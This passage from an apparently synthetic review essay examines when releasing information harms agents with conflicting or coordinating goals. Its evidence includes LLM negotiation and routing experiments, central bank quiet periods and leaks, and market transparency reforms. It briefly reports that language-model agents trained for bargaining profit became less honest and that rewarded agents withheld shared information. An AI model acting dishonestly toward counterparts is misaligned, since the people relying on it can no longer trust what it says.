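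Knowing another agent's exact values is more useful when a good trade is hard to find. In another task, two agents traded goods they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, knowing the other's exact values instead of a ranking lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best trade with a ranking, and used the extra detail to demand a larger share. In one group of markets, it went from making 0.63 to 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but lowered the total. With ten kinds of goods, exact values increased the total for nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

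Erdogan and colleagues also changed the objective in one comparison. In 30 of these markets, a mediator run by the same model proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and both agents then accepted or rejected it. The mediator did best with exact values. When the self-interested agents negotiated directly, all four models tested did better with rankings only. This resembles the guessing game, in which the same news harmed rivals but not a team. But the mediator also replaced a conversation with a single proposal, so the difference in goals may not fully explain the reversal.

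How much the agents lost also depends on the measure of welfare. In a third task, a buyer and a seller bargained over one good whose total gain was fixed. When GPT-5.1 agents could send four messages, full disclosure raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 70% to 93%. But the deals became very unequal, with the average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Transparency therefore increased the agents' total gains, but the coarser information would score higher on a measure that also includes equality, like the one in the stock market study.

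These results come from models that used little reasoning before answering, and they may not hold for models that think longer or negotiate with the same partner many times. The reported uncertainty covers differences between markets but not between repeated answers to the same prompt.

Information had much less effect on whether agents reached a deal in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). Five models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with up to six rounds of offers, and a profitable deal always existed. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, whether both, one or neither of the agents knew the other's limit.

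Unexpectedly, the side with more information did worse in all five models, because it gave way to its uninformed opponent's extreme opening offers. A buyer played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52% of the gain when both sides knew everything, 70% when only the seller knew the other side's limit, and 32% when only the buyer did.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that having more information did not reliably help an agent. Telling agents more about their partners raised their joint welfare by about 5%, but buyers gained and sellers lost, even when the sellers received the information. In a smaller auction test by Erdogan and colleagues, the informed side did take a larger share. The rules of the negotiation seem to matter as much as which side knows more.

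When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to earn more from bargaining, the agents became stronger negotiators but less honest. A buyer and seller trained together gained less in total than an untrained pair. Because the training changed how well the agents pursued profit and not how far their interests diverged, it can't show how conflict affects sensitivity to released information.

### A warning that sends everyone to the same road

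Information can make outcomes much worse for artificial agents even when their interests hardly conflict. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if all the agents use it. If they split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes.

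The agents always knew their own recent routes and travel times. The experimenters varied only the message that all of them received each morning.

| Morning message | Share who took the road that was less crowded the day before | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 69% | 71 |
| Name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 |
| Name of the less crowded road, with a warning | 4% | 95 |

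The warning was that many drivers would see the same information and might crowd the recommended road. It contained no new facts about traffic, but it changed the choice of half the agents. Nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that never happened, and were still doing so after 100 rounds.

When 47 agents use one road and 3 use the other, a trip on the crowded road takes about 95 minutes. An agent that switched roads alone would cut its trip to 26 minutes and also shorten the trips of the 46 left behind, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Conflicting objectives do not explain it, because both the individual and the group would gain if a few agents changed roads. Like overshooting in response to old traffic reports, it could happen even among agents that share an objective.

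A likely explanation is that the agents are too similar. All 50 run on the same model, so the same sentence leads them to the same choice. Hammond and colleagues warned of such correlated failures, because many AI agents will probably run on a small number of underlying models. Warning only some agents reduced the problem. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes when everyone received only yesterday's travel times, 65 when 5 of the 20 got the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 got it. The few warned agents offset the others' tendency to crowd onto the road that was faster yesterday.

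The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default level of reasoning, kept choosing one road even without the warning, and its trips took about 92 minutes.

Groups of 20 people needed about 62 minutes with or without the warning, because some habitually followed the reports and others avoided them. When five people shared the roads with 15 GPT agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Ezaki and colleagues point out that the group average can therefore be acceptable even when people who send an AI agent in their place fare badly.

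Comparable evidence does not yet exist for matching systems, which pair students with schools or workers with employers. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests whether language models report their preferences honestly when five applicants are matched to five places. It gives every agent complete information in every trial, on the grounds that this makes manipulation easiest, so it can't show how agents would behave with less information.

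### When agents decide what to share

In the experiments above, the designers decided what to release. But agents often hold information themselves, and conflicting objectives then affect how much they share. *s³* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train groups of agents on a task where each agent held one number the others needed. When the agents shared a reward, about 80% of the groups learned to have each agent announce its number once. When each agent was rewarded only for its own answer, the agents stopped sharing, because each did better by waiting for the others to go first. Individual rewards did not cause this problem in a search task where agents had no reason to hold back.

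Hammond and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the strategic value of information. A selfish agent wants to protect what it alone knows, and others may not believe even an honest agent. For example, the seller of a good used car would like to reveal its condition, but buyers can't take the seller's word for it.

The report adds that the problem can disappear if agents can prove what they know. The seller of the best car has good reason to show an inspection report. Buyers then assume that a car without one is not the best, so the seller of the second-best car shows one too, and so on until only the worst car has none. AI agents might be able to go further by revealing information only on the condition that the other side doesn't use it against them, perhaps using cryptography or readable code. The report presents these ideas as research directions and includes no tests of them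 with modern AI agents.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested changes to incentives and visibility separately. Its language-model agents could help one another by sending information without losing anything, but many did not because helping brought them no reward. Paying agents to share made some models respond to requests more often. Hiding public messages, other agents' earnings and the agent's own private notes helped some models that cooperated only weakly, but the paper warns that this can also remove signals that more sophisticated agents use to coordinate. Combining the two changes would be closer to the missing test, because it could show whether visible earnings do less harm when agents are rewarded for sharing.

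Whether information about others encourages cooperation also depends on the kind of information. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learning agents cooperated less when they could recognise their opponents. Selfish agents used this to find partners who always cooperated and to avoid those who would retaliate. Showing agents more of each opponent's past actions reduced this effect.

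In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), information about an opponent's plans had the opposite effect. The paper extends games in which players submit readable programs to cases where each program has only partial information about the other. In its experiments, the programs cooperated more as transparency increased. The paper calls this cooperation "collusion" and predicts similar behaviour from leading language models, although its own programs are far simpler.

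Such cooperation already has practical effects in pricing software. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted algorithms that set prices partly from data about competitors. Where two stations competed, their margins rose by 28%. The stations gained from responding closely to one another, at drivers' expense.

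## Evidence from central banks and financial markets

When a central bank releases information, thousands of traders with opposed interests can respond within minutes, and market data record what they do. Dwarakanath and colleagues cite three studies for their claim about sensitivity, all of them on central banks. One is about why these banks fall silent before policy meetings, and the other two are about how much they should reveal.

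### Silence before policy meetings

Many central banks stop discussing policy in public shortly before they meet to set interest rates. At the US Federal Reserve, the silence lasts from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods*. The European Central Bank (ECB) stays silent for the seven days before a meeting. The ECB's *What is the quiet period* explains that markets are "extremely sensitive" to the bank's communication at that time and that silence helps prevent excessive volatility and speculation.

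Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2009), in *Purdah*, tested this reasoning for the Federal Reserve by comparing how markets reacted to policymakers' statements during the blackout shortly before meetings and at other times. Short-term interest rates reacted three to four times as strongly to statements made during the blackout. Those statements also increased market volatility, while statements at other times reduced it.

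Traders respond more just before a meeting, but this doesn't require conflicting objectives or a wish to match other traders. Suppose they see a 50% chance that the central bank will raise its rate by 0.25 percentage points. A policymaker's hint at a rise six weeks before the meeting might lift that chance only to 60%, because much can still change. The same hint three days before the meeting might lift it to 90%. The expected rate rises by 0.025 points in the first case and by 0.1 points, four times as much, in the second. A lone investor would respond in the same way. The study did not compare markets that differed in how much traders' objectives conflicted or how much they wanted to match one another.

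The conflict in this case is among the policymakers who speak. In *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, Rieder and Gnan (2021) describe the danger of "communications arms races", in which members of a rate-setting committee use public appearances to push markets towards their own preferred policies. This leaves the committee less room to decide, so a quiet period can be useful even if traders respond perfectly to everything they hear. The Federal Reserve lengthened its blackout from seven days to ten in 2017 for a similar reason, since committee members receive the draft policy options ten days before they meet.

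Rieder and Gnan had access to the ECB's confidential records of who broke the quiet period between October 2008 and December 2021. Of 991 statements, 134 broke the rules, or about one per quiet period. The median market reaction to a breach was up to twice that of an ordinary speech. Breaches moved interest rates 50–80% as much as the ECB's decisions did on average. Only breaches by members from large countries or the ECB's executive board had this effect. Short-term rates moved most, which suggests that traders learned more about the timing of a decision than about the direction of policy.

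Some breaches may reflect national interests. Members broke the rules more often when inflation in their own country was further from the ECB's target, or when its long-term interest rates were higher relative to Germany's. But heads of national central banks who temporarily had no vote under the ECB's rotation system did not break the rules more often. We would expect them to do so if breaches were mainly a way to influence colleagues.

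*Information Acquisition ahead of Monetary Policy Announcements* (2022) finds that while a central bank is silent, traders exchange more information with one another when they disagree strongly, which makes their expectations more accurate on average. These exchanges partly replace what the central bank would have told them.

More communication has also calmed markets. The Federal Reserve began issuing regular statements after its meetings in 1999, and Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) found that surprising policy decisions no longer increased volatility after this change, probably because traders no longer had to guess why the bank had surprised them.

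### How to recognise an over-reaction

Prices can jump after an announcement because traders have learned something true from it, because they are responding to an error in it, or because each expects the others to respond. *Greenspan Shrugs* tries to separate these explanations by examining volatility in the market for 30-year US government bonds around the speeches, testimony and policy meetings of Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the size of a jump alone, so we need to know what happens later.

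Suppose an announcement suggests that a share is worth $10 more than traders thought, but in past announcements of this kind, only 60% of the suggested change turned out to be real on average. If traders know this, the price should rise by $6 at once, and any later change should average zero. If it rises by $8, it will later fall by $2 on average.

Let k be the fraction of the announced change that proves real on average, and let b be the fraction by which the price responds at once. Then

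average later change ÷ first change = k/b − 1

| First price change | Average later change | Ratio | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | +1 | too weak |
| +6 | 0 | 0 | right |
| +8 | −2 | −0.25 | too strong |
| +12 | −6 | −0.5 | too strong |

A price move of 6 is the best forecast available, though it might look dramatic. If announcements of this kind were always accurate, a move of 10 would be right. The test requires many announcements because other news also moves the price and can hide the pattern in any single case.

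Some strong reactions in European markets seem justified, and others don't. Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri (2025), in research summarised by the Banque de France, found that what ECB policymakers say between meetings often moves markets at least as much as the ECB's official announcements, especially medium- and long-term interest rates. These statements also often signal the next decision early. Before ECB rate rises, for example, market interest rates tended to go up in response to officials' hints. Traders were therefore right to react, although this doesn't prove that they reacted by the right amount.

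Anonymous leaks provide better evidence of over-reaction than the Federal Reserve study. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, collected 368 leaks from 2002 to 2021, using news reports that cite unnamed sources within the ECB or the euro area's national central banks. They measured how interest rates changed from five minutes before each leak to thirty minutes after it. Leaks can cause major market reactions, although they generally reveal little about upcoming decisions. In the formula, k is then close to zero while b is not, so most of the initial move should later reverse. However, a leak that reveals nothing useful about the next meeting might still contain information about later policy.

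Leaks also tend to push against the recent trend in short-term interest rates, as we would expect if some policymakers leaked information because they disliked where the market was heading. The conflict would again be among the people releasing the information, or between them and the market, not among the traders who respond.

Rieder and Gnan similarly found that the number of quiet-period breaches before a meeting did not predict whether policy would change. This is weaker evidence of over-reaction, because if traders expect a rate rise and a policymaker correctly says there won't be one, market interest rates should fall sharply even though policy stays the same. A better test would compare the direction of each statement with both the decision that followed and what traders had expected beforehand.

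Even if prices later reverse, their first reaction was not necessarily too strong. On the day of a Federal Reserve decision, the bank publishes a written statement and the chair then holds a press conference. Prices sometimes reverse their initial move during the press conference. Byun, Fees and colleagues find that what the chair says helps explain these reversals. If the chair adds something new that points the other way, prices should reverse even if traders understood the statement perfectly.

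Official figures that are later corrected offer another test, because the correction reveals the original error. In Morris and Shin's model, private errors cancel out in a large group, so

average forecast = w × published figure + (1 − w) × true figure

Suppose a statistics office reports economic growth of 2% and later corrects this to 1%. If forecasters' average estimate before the correction was 1.6%, they gave the published figure a weight of 0.6. If that figure was only as precise as each forecaster's private information, a weight of 0.5 would have made their forecasts most accurate, so they relied on the figure too much.

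This was not necessarily bad for them as a group. The shopkeepers in the new street also gave the released information more weight than its accuracy justified, and they would have gained by giving it even more. None of these studies of market reactions measures how much weight would be best for the group.

Price changes alone are hard to interpret, as a recent dispute in the United States shows. Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve, wants the bank to communicate less and play a smaller part in shaping market expectations. Long-term interest rates on US government debt have risen since June 2026. Warsh argued that they rose because investors were learning to respond to economic data instead of trying to anticipate the Federal Reserve. Capital Economics' *Warsh shows why quality trumps quantity in central bank communications* rejects this argument. The rise alone doesn't support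 it, since investors might also demand higher rates because they expect more inflation or are less sure what the central bank will do. A better test would be whether interest rates now respond more strongly to economic data, and whether those responses last.

### Why partial disclosure can be best

The other two studies that Dwarakanath and colleagues cite both conclude, for different reasons, that a central bank should often be less than fully transparent. *Optimal Economic Transparency* (Walsh, 2007) models a central bank that wants to limit swings in inflation and output. Average inflation in the model is zero however much the bank reveals, so the model is about the stability of inflation, not its level.

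Two kinds of disturbance affect the economy: changes in demand and changes in firms' costs. The central bank has an imperfect forecast of each and sets its interest rate in response. It offsets most or all of any change in demand that it expects, but only part of the effect of changes in costs.

Firms can see the interest rate but not the reason for it. If the bank raises the rate because it expects strong demand, firms may suspect that it expects costs to rise. They then change their prices for the wrong reason, and inflation moves even if the bank was right about demand. A bank that makes no announcements therefore does best to offset slightly less than all of an expected change in demand, about 95% with Walsh's main numbers. If the bank announces its short-term target for output, firms can work out its forecasts of both demand and costs, and they no longer mistake one for the other.

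But the announcement also passes on any errors in the bank's forecast of costs. Each firm wants to keep its prices in line with other firms' prices. In Walsh's main example, a firm setting its price gives a weight of one half to the prices it expects from the other firms that are changing theirs. Walsh notes that this rule has the same basic form as the agents' rule in Morris and Shin's model. An error in the announcement therefore affects a firm's prices both through its own forecast of costs and through what it expects other firms to charge.

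The table gives Walsh's results when either no firm or every firm hears the announcement. The loss measures how far the bank is from its goals.

| | Variance of inflation | Variance of output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0.70 | 0.54 | 7.78 |
| All firms hear it, bank's policy unchanged | 0.76 | 0.54 | 8.16 |
| All firms hear it, bank adjusts its policy | 0.74 | 0.48 | 7.60 |

Whether transparency helps depends partly on whether the bank changes its own behaviour. If the bank starts making announcements but otherwise behaves as before, its loss rises by about 5%. If it also adjusts its policy, its loss is about 2% lower than with no announcement. The adjusted policy completely cancels expected changes in demand, and it responds less to the bank's forecast of costs because firms now react to that forecast too. Inflation still varies more than it did without the announcement,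 but output varies less.

Walsh then lets the announcement reach only some firms, as a speech might reach fewer than a widely reported publication. The loss is lowest when 72.5% of firms hear it. Those firms learn something useful, but they also know that more than a quarter of firms have not heard the announcement. They can therefore infer less from it about what other firms will charge, so they rely on it less than they would if every firm had heard it.

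The best share of firms to inform depends on which of the bank's forecasts is less reliable. In the next table, one forecast becomes less precise while the other stays as in the main example, where both signals have an error variance of 0.4.

| Error variance of the signal that changes | Best share if the cost signal changes | Best share if the demand signal changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15% |
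| 0.2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 100% |

A central bank that forecasts costs badly should make its announcement to fewer firms, because the announcement would spread its errors. If it forecasts demand badly, it should inform more firms, because otherwise firms will mistake its responses to wrong demand forecasts for news about costs. The best share of firms to inform rises to 82.5% if changes in demand are persistent and falls to 50% if changes in costs are persistent. More accurate forecasts of either kind always reduce the loss, which Walsh points out is consistent with Svensson's reply to Morris and Shin.

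The harm in Walsh's model comes from coordination, since firms want to match one another's prices. The firms also conflict with the bank's goal of stability, because they ignore how their prices affect it. But Walsh never varies the size of this conflict, so the results aren't evidence that more conflict makes firms more sensitive to announcements. Walsh also cautions that the bank's loss function probably undervalues transparency. When firms have more information in common, they set more similar prices, which reduces the waste from arbitrary price differences. A measure that included this benefit would probably favour telling more firms.

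Van der Cruijsen, Eijffinger and Hoogduin, in *Optimal Central Bank Transparency*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Up to a point, more openness helps people forecast inflation. Beyond that point, people may attach too much weight to the conditions under which a forecast holds, or the amount of information may confuse them. They then rely more on past inflation when they set prices, so inflation takes longer to settle after a disturbance. Data on 100 central banks support the idea that inflation settles fastest at an intermediate level of transparency. But central banks choose how open to be, and other differences between countries may explain part of the pattern.

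This argument applies even without conflicting objectives or a wish to match others. The same hundred pages of forecasts could confuse someone managing only their own savings. Savage's argument that information can't hurt a lone decision maker assumes that ignoring it takes no effort, but people have to sort through information before they know what to ignore.

The fuller model of the economy in Angeletos, Iovino and La'O's *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (2011) gives less support to the worry about over-reaction, although they acknowledge that the market's response to noisy public news often "feels 'excessive'". Firms in the model also have a reason to follow one another, because each sells more when the whole economy is doing well. This motive benefits society as well as the firms, so acting on it does no harm in itself.

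In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, more precise public information always raises welfare when booms and recessions come from changes in technology or in what people want, however strongly firms want to follow one another. It may make total output more volatile, but the benefit of reducing arbitrary differences between prices always outweighs that harm. Information can reduce welfare when booms and recessions come from changes in market distortions, such as firms' power to charge high prices. This agrees with Angeletos and Pavan's earlier, more abstract work. Using the mix of causes that other economists have estimated for the United States, Angeletos and colleagues find that information is beneficial overall. However, they assume that firms can change their prices freely, whereas in Walsh's model only half of them can do so in any period.

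### Markets that began publishing orders and trades

Financial markets have also changed how much traders can see of one another's offers and transactions. Buyers and sellers clearly have conflicting objectives over price, yet transparency has had quite different effects in different markets.

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the order book is the list of offers not yet accepted. In April 1990 the Toronto Stock Exchange began showing its order book to the public. *Should Securities Markets Be Transparent?* (Madhavan, Porter and Weaver, 2005) compared trading before and after the change. Trading became more expensive, and share prices fell and became more volatile.

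The likely reason is that a visible offer helps other traders at the expense of the person who made it. If you publicly offer to sell a share for $10 and good news makes it worth $11, someone can buy it from you before you withdraw the offer. This is more likely when more people can see your offer, so you may ask for a higher price or not offer the share at all. This fits the concern about conflicting objectives, though the harm comes from traders holding back rather than over-reacting to news. The exchange opened its order book both on the trading floor and on its automated system, so neither could serve as a comparison group for the other.

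The New York Stock Exchange made a similar change in 2002, with better results. Boehmer, Saar and Yu found in *Lifting the Veil* (2005) that traders became more careful, placing smaller orders and cancelling them sooner. But a typical order moved the share price less than before, so trading became cheaper in this respect. Transparency about orders can therefore make the traders who make offers more cautious without driving them away.

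Publishing completed trades helped customers in the US corporate bond market. Before July 2002, an investor who wanted to buy a company's bond usually had to ask dealers for prices, with no public record of what others had recently paid. From that month, dealers had to report their trades, and the regulator published them for a growing number of bonds. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, found that large dealers lost market share and that trading costs fell by about half for bonds whose trades were published. Costs also fell by about a fifth for other bonds, perhaps because investors could use the published prices to judge what similar bonds were worth.

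The regulator added bonds in stages, so Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) could compare bonds before and after their trades became public. In *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, they report that prices for the same bond varied less within a day in every stage. This variation fell most, by 24.7%, in the last stage, which consisted mainly of riskier bonds. But trading in those bonds fell by 41.3%. Investors who still traded had less reason to fear a bad price, but others may have found it harder to trade.

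In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. US rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis required many swaps to trade on electronic platforms where customers could compare quotes from several dealers. In *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*, Benos, Payne and Vasios (2020) compared the swaps most affected with a control group and found that measures of trading conditions, including how widely prices varied, improved by 12–19%.

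The study attributes the improvement to stronger competition among dealers. Because the reform changed how people traded as well as what they could see, the study can't measure the effect of information alone. Dealers also moved much of their euro swap trading with one another from the United States to Europe. This is consistent with an attempt to avoid the new rules and protect their market power, which suggests they expected to lose from the change.

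Prices can move closer together without customers gaining. After the Danish authorities published concrete prices, producers used the figures to watch their rivals, and the differences between firms shrank because the cheapest offers disappeared. Bond prices also moved closer together, but investors used the published figures to recognise when a dealer was charging too much, and their trading costs fell.

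## Ways to release information with less harm

A regulator that expects a release to do harm can delay the figures, as in the simulated stock market, or wait until they are more precise. It can also publish less detail, tell fewer people, give different people different messages, or change what agents gain by responding.

### Publishing group averages

Arefizadeh and colleagues study firms that invest in security. A firm's investment also protects the firms connected to it, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Firm i's payoff is

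Uᵢ = Sᵢ(xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ) − cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is its own investment, wᵢⱼ is the fraction of firm j's investment that also protects firm i, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit. The benefit Sᵢ rises with total protection, but more and more slowly. If bᵢ is what the firm would invest on its own, its best response to the others' latest investments is

xᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ)

Investments are therefore strategic substitutes. An authority that sees every investment sorts the firms into fixed groups and publishes only each group's average. The firms follow the same rule as before but use the average of firm j's group in place of xⱼ.

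In one of the paper's examples, ten firms are grouped to minimise free-riding, which is the fraction by which a firm invests less than it would on its own. This grouping puts firms 1, 5 and 8 together, pairs 2 with 9, puts 3, 6, 7 and 10 together, and leaves 4 alone. The table shows the results of solving the model with the paper's figures.

| | All investments published | Only group averages published |
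|---|---|---|
| Firm 3 (152 on its own) | 7 | 98 |
| Firm 6 (170 on its own) | 0 | 49 |
| Firm 10 (627 on its own) | 556 | 497 |
| Total investment of the ten firms | 4,120 | 4,280 |
| Total free-riding | 3.96 | 3.04 |

Free-riding falls by almost a quarter, but the sum of payoffs drops slightly, by about 0.2%, because firms can end up buying protection they already have. For example, a quarter of firm 10's investment protects firm 3. When firm 3 can see that firm 10 invests 556, it invests almost nothing itself. When it sees only its group's average of 193, it assumes that firm 10 invests that amount, so it invests more and ends up with 227 units of protection although it wanted 152.

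Everything the authority publishes is true, but the remedy works only while firms assume that each member invests the average. Arefizadeh and colleagues consider this reasonable. They also assume there are so many firms that each one's knowledge of its own investment makes little difference, which is doubtful with ten firms. Firm 2 can work out exactly what firm 9 invests by doubling their pair's average and subtracting its own investment. Firm 3 could notice, round after round, that it is better protected than it expected.

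The best grouping is also hard to find. A computer can check all 115,975 ways to group ten firms, but fifty firms have more than 10⁴⁷ possible groupings, which is too many to check. The paper's method first allows any two firms to be grouped "partly", which turns the search into a problem that standard software solves quickly. It then sorts the firms into the groups that best fit this solution. For the ten firms, this produced the same grouping as checking every possibility. The authority can also set a minimum group size to protect the firms' privacy. With a minimum of three, firm 4 joins firms 2 and 9.

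### Telling only some agents

In Morris and Shin's matching contest, agents rely too much on a public signal because they know that everyone else has seen it. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, which appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 2008, ask what happens if only a share P of the agents receive it. The weight that recipients put on the signal is then

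w = p / (p + q(1 − rP))

This is the earlier formula with rP in place of r. A recipient still wants to match the average action, but the agents who haven't seen the signal follow their private information, which is right on average. The signal is therefore less useful for predicting what others will do, so recipients have less reason to give it more weight than its precision justifies.

The best share of agents to inform is (p + q)/(3rq), or everyone if this is more than 1. The table uses the troublesome case from earlier, with r = 0.75, q = 1 and p = 0.1. Welfare is the average payoff over all agents.

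| Share who receive the signal | Their weight on it | Welfare | Recipients' payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | −1.00 | – | −1.00 |
| 25% | 0.11 | −0.98 | −0.58 | −1.11 |
| 49% (best) | 0.14 | −0.97 | −0.55 | −1.37 |
| 75% | 0.19 | −1.01 | −0.63 | −2.15 |
| 100% | 0.29 | −1.33 | −1.33 | – |

Releasing the signal to about half of the agents gives slightly higher average welfare than silence and much higher average welfare than telling everyone. But the uninformed agents do worse than under silence, and even slightly worse than if everyone had heard the signal, because the recipients beat them in the contest. This transfers a large amount of welfare from the uninformed agents to the recipients.

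Releasing the public signal to only some agents can be best even when it is somewhat more precise than the private signals, so Svensson's reply to Morris and Shin does not refute this argument. But the gain can be tiny. If both signals have a precision of 1 and r is 0.75, the best share of agents to inform is 89%, which raises welfare to −0.67 from the −0.68 reached when everyone is informed. If the public signal is at least twice as precise as the private ones, everyone should receive it.

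Cornand and Heinemann suggest that central banks could limit their audience by giving speeches without publishing them, briefing a few journalists, releasing information at irregular times or placing it deep in a website. Recipients might pass the information on, but they would lose their advantage if everybody had it. They also have reason to distort what they pass on, so others will trust it less than an official statement.

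An authority can avoid creating outsiders by giving each group a different piece of information. Morris and Shin proposed this in 2007, and Trabelsi (2024), in *Welfare fragmented information effects*, finds that it reduces over-reaction. Suppose the public signal in the table combines two independent surveys, each with a precision of 0.05, and the authority gives one survey to each half of the agents. Each agent puts a weight of 0.07 on the survey they receive, and welfare is again −0.97. This works only if the evidence can be split into independent parts and the groups don't share their information with each other.

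### Giving drivers different advice

The trouble with a traffic announcement is that all drivers respond in the same way. Das, Kamenica and Mirka show in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, a reprint of work from 2017) that a planner can reduce congestion by choosing carefully what drivers learn. According to *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023), Das et al.'s examples established that public messages, including full disclosure, generally cannot produce the best traffic pattern and that private messages can do better.

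In an invented example based on the two-road model of Cianfanelli and colleagues, 100 drivers choose between a highway and a back road. With n cars on it, the highway takes 10 + n/5 minutes on clear days and 50 + n/5 minutes on days with an accident, which are half of all days. The back road always takes 30 + n/5 minutes, where n is the number of cars on the back road.

| What drivers learn | Cars on the highway, clear day | Cars on the highway, accident | Average trip (minutes) |
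|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Whether there is an accident | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Private advice on which road to take | 75 | 25 | 37.5 |

The split in the last row is the best possible. The planner achieves it by recommending the highway to 75 randomly chosen drivers on clear days and to 25 after an accident. Drivers know this rule, but each sees only their own recommendation.

Selfish drivers have good reason to follow this advice. A driver told to take the highway can infer a 75% chance that the day is clear, so the highway takes 32.5 minutes on average and the back road 37.5. A driver told to take the back road can infer a 75% chance of an accident, so the back road takes 42.5 minutes on average and the highway 47.5. On a clear day, 25 drivers spend 35 minutes on the back road without knowing that the highway would have taken 25 minutes. Since the planner picks them at random,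 everyone takes the same share of these longer trips over time.

A vaguer public announcement would not have helped. If all drivers believe that an accident has probability μ, they divide themselves among the routes so that each trip takes 30 + 20μ minutes on average. Whatever the announcement, μ must average one half over many days, so the average trip stays at 40 minutes. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) similarly shows that when drivers are unsure how much traffic there will be, no public message beats full disclosure on networks built by joining roads side by side or end to end.

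Private advice works only when travel times are uncertain enough. Suppose the highway is on average 5 minutes slower than the back road when both are empty. Under the conditions that Cianfanelli and colleagues derive, the planner can achieve the best split only if the highway's travel time varies by at least about 13 minutes above and below its average. Otherwise, drivers who are told to take the highway will not believe that it is clear often enough to be worth the risk. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends such conditions to larger networks, assuming that the planner observes the exact state of every road and that drivers know how likely each state is.

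### Making agents pay for the harm they cause

Advice can reduce harm without changing the drivers' conflict with social welfare, while a charge can reduce the conflict itself. In the earlier advertising example, sellers learn that a unit of advertising will bring in s, of which a share L comes from other sellers' customers. Each responds with k = s, although (1 − L)s would be best for the group.

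Suppose sellers must pay L × s for each extra unit, and the authority divides the revenue equally among them. A seller's own advertising hardly affects its refund, so an extra unit is worth (1 − L)s to the seller, and each seller advertises that amount. At L = 0.75, the release raises welfare by 0.03s² instead of lowering it by 0.25s².

The charge must change with the news, because a fixed fee per unit would reduce advertising by the same amount whatever s is, and sellers would respond to news just as strongly as before. One solution is to charge a percentage of what the advertising earns. The authority then doesn't need to know s, but it must estimate L. The next table shows the effect of setting the wrong charge when L is 0.75.

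| Charge per unit | Sellers' response | Effect of the release on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | −0.25s² |
| 0.5s | 0.5s | 0 |
| 0.75s | 0.25s | +0.03s² |
| 0.9s | 0.1s | +0.02s² |

A charge that is somewhat too high does little damage, but one that is much too low leaves the release harmful.

Tolls would also reduce the harm on the two roads. On clear days, a highway toll worth 10 minutes of a driver's time would lead 75 drivers to choose the highway, even if everyone knew it was clear. After an accident, the back road would need the same toll. The average trip would take 37.5 minutes, as with private advice, but the planner wouldn't have to keep anything from the drivers. In the matching contest, employers could weaken analysts' motive to follow the crowd by paying them for accuracy rather than for staying close to their colleagues.

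*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) compared a tax with tailored recommendations in a laboratory experiment. Groups of five chose between a shared resource that could become crowded and an alternative with an uncertain payoff. Without any intervention, two of the five used the shared resource on average, as the theory predicted. The tax reduced this to 1.4 and improved welfare. The recommendations raised it to 2.5 and reduced welfare, even though participants followed them 75% of the time. Evidently, advice that most people follow can still fail if everyone who ignores it adds to the crowd. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to rely on calculations like those for the two roads, which assume that everyone follows the advice.

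### The case against withholding

Withholding information can also do far more harm than it prevents. If one of two roads is blocked each day and nobody knows which, half the drivers get stuck, and the longer the blockage lasts, the more time they lose. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) cites a proof by Massicot and Langbort that keeping drivers uninformed can be arbitrarily worse than telling them everything. By contrast, the harm from informed drivers choosing routes selfishly is limited where delays rise linearly with traffic.

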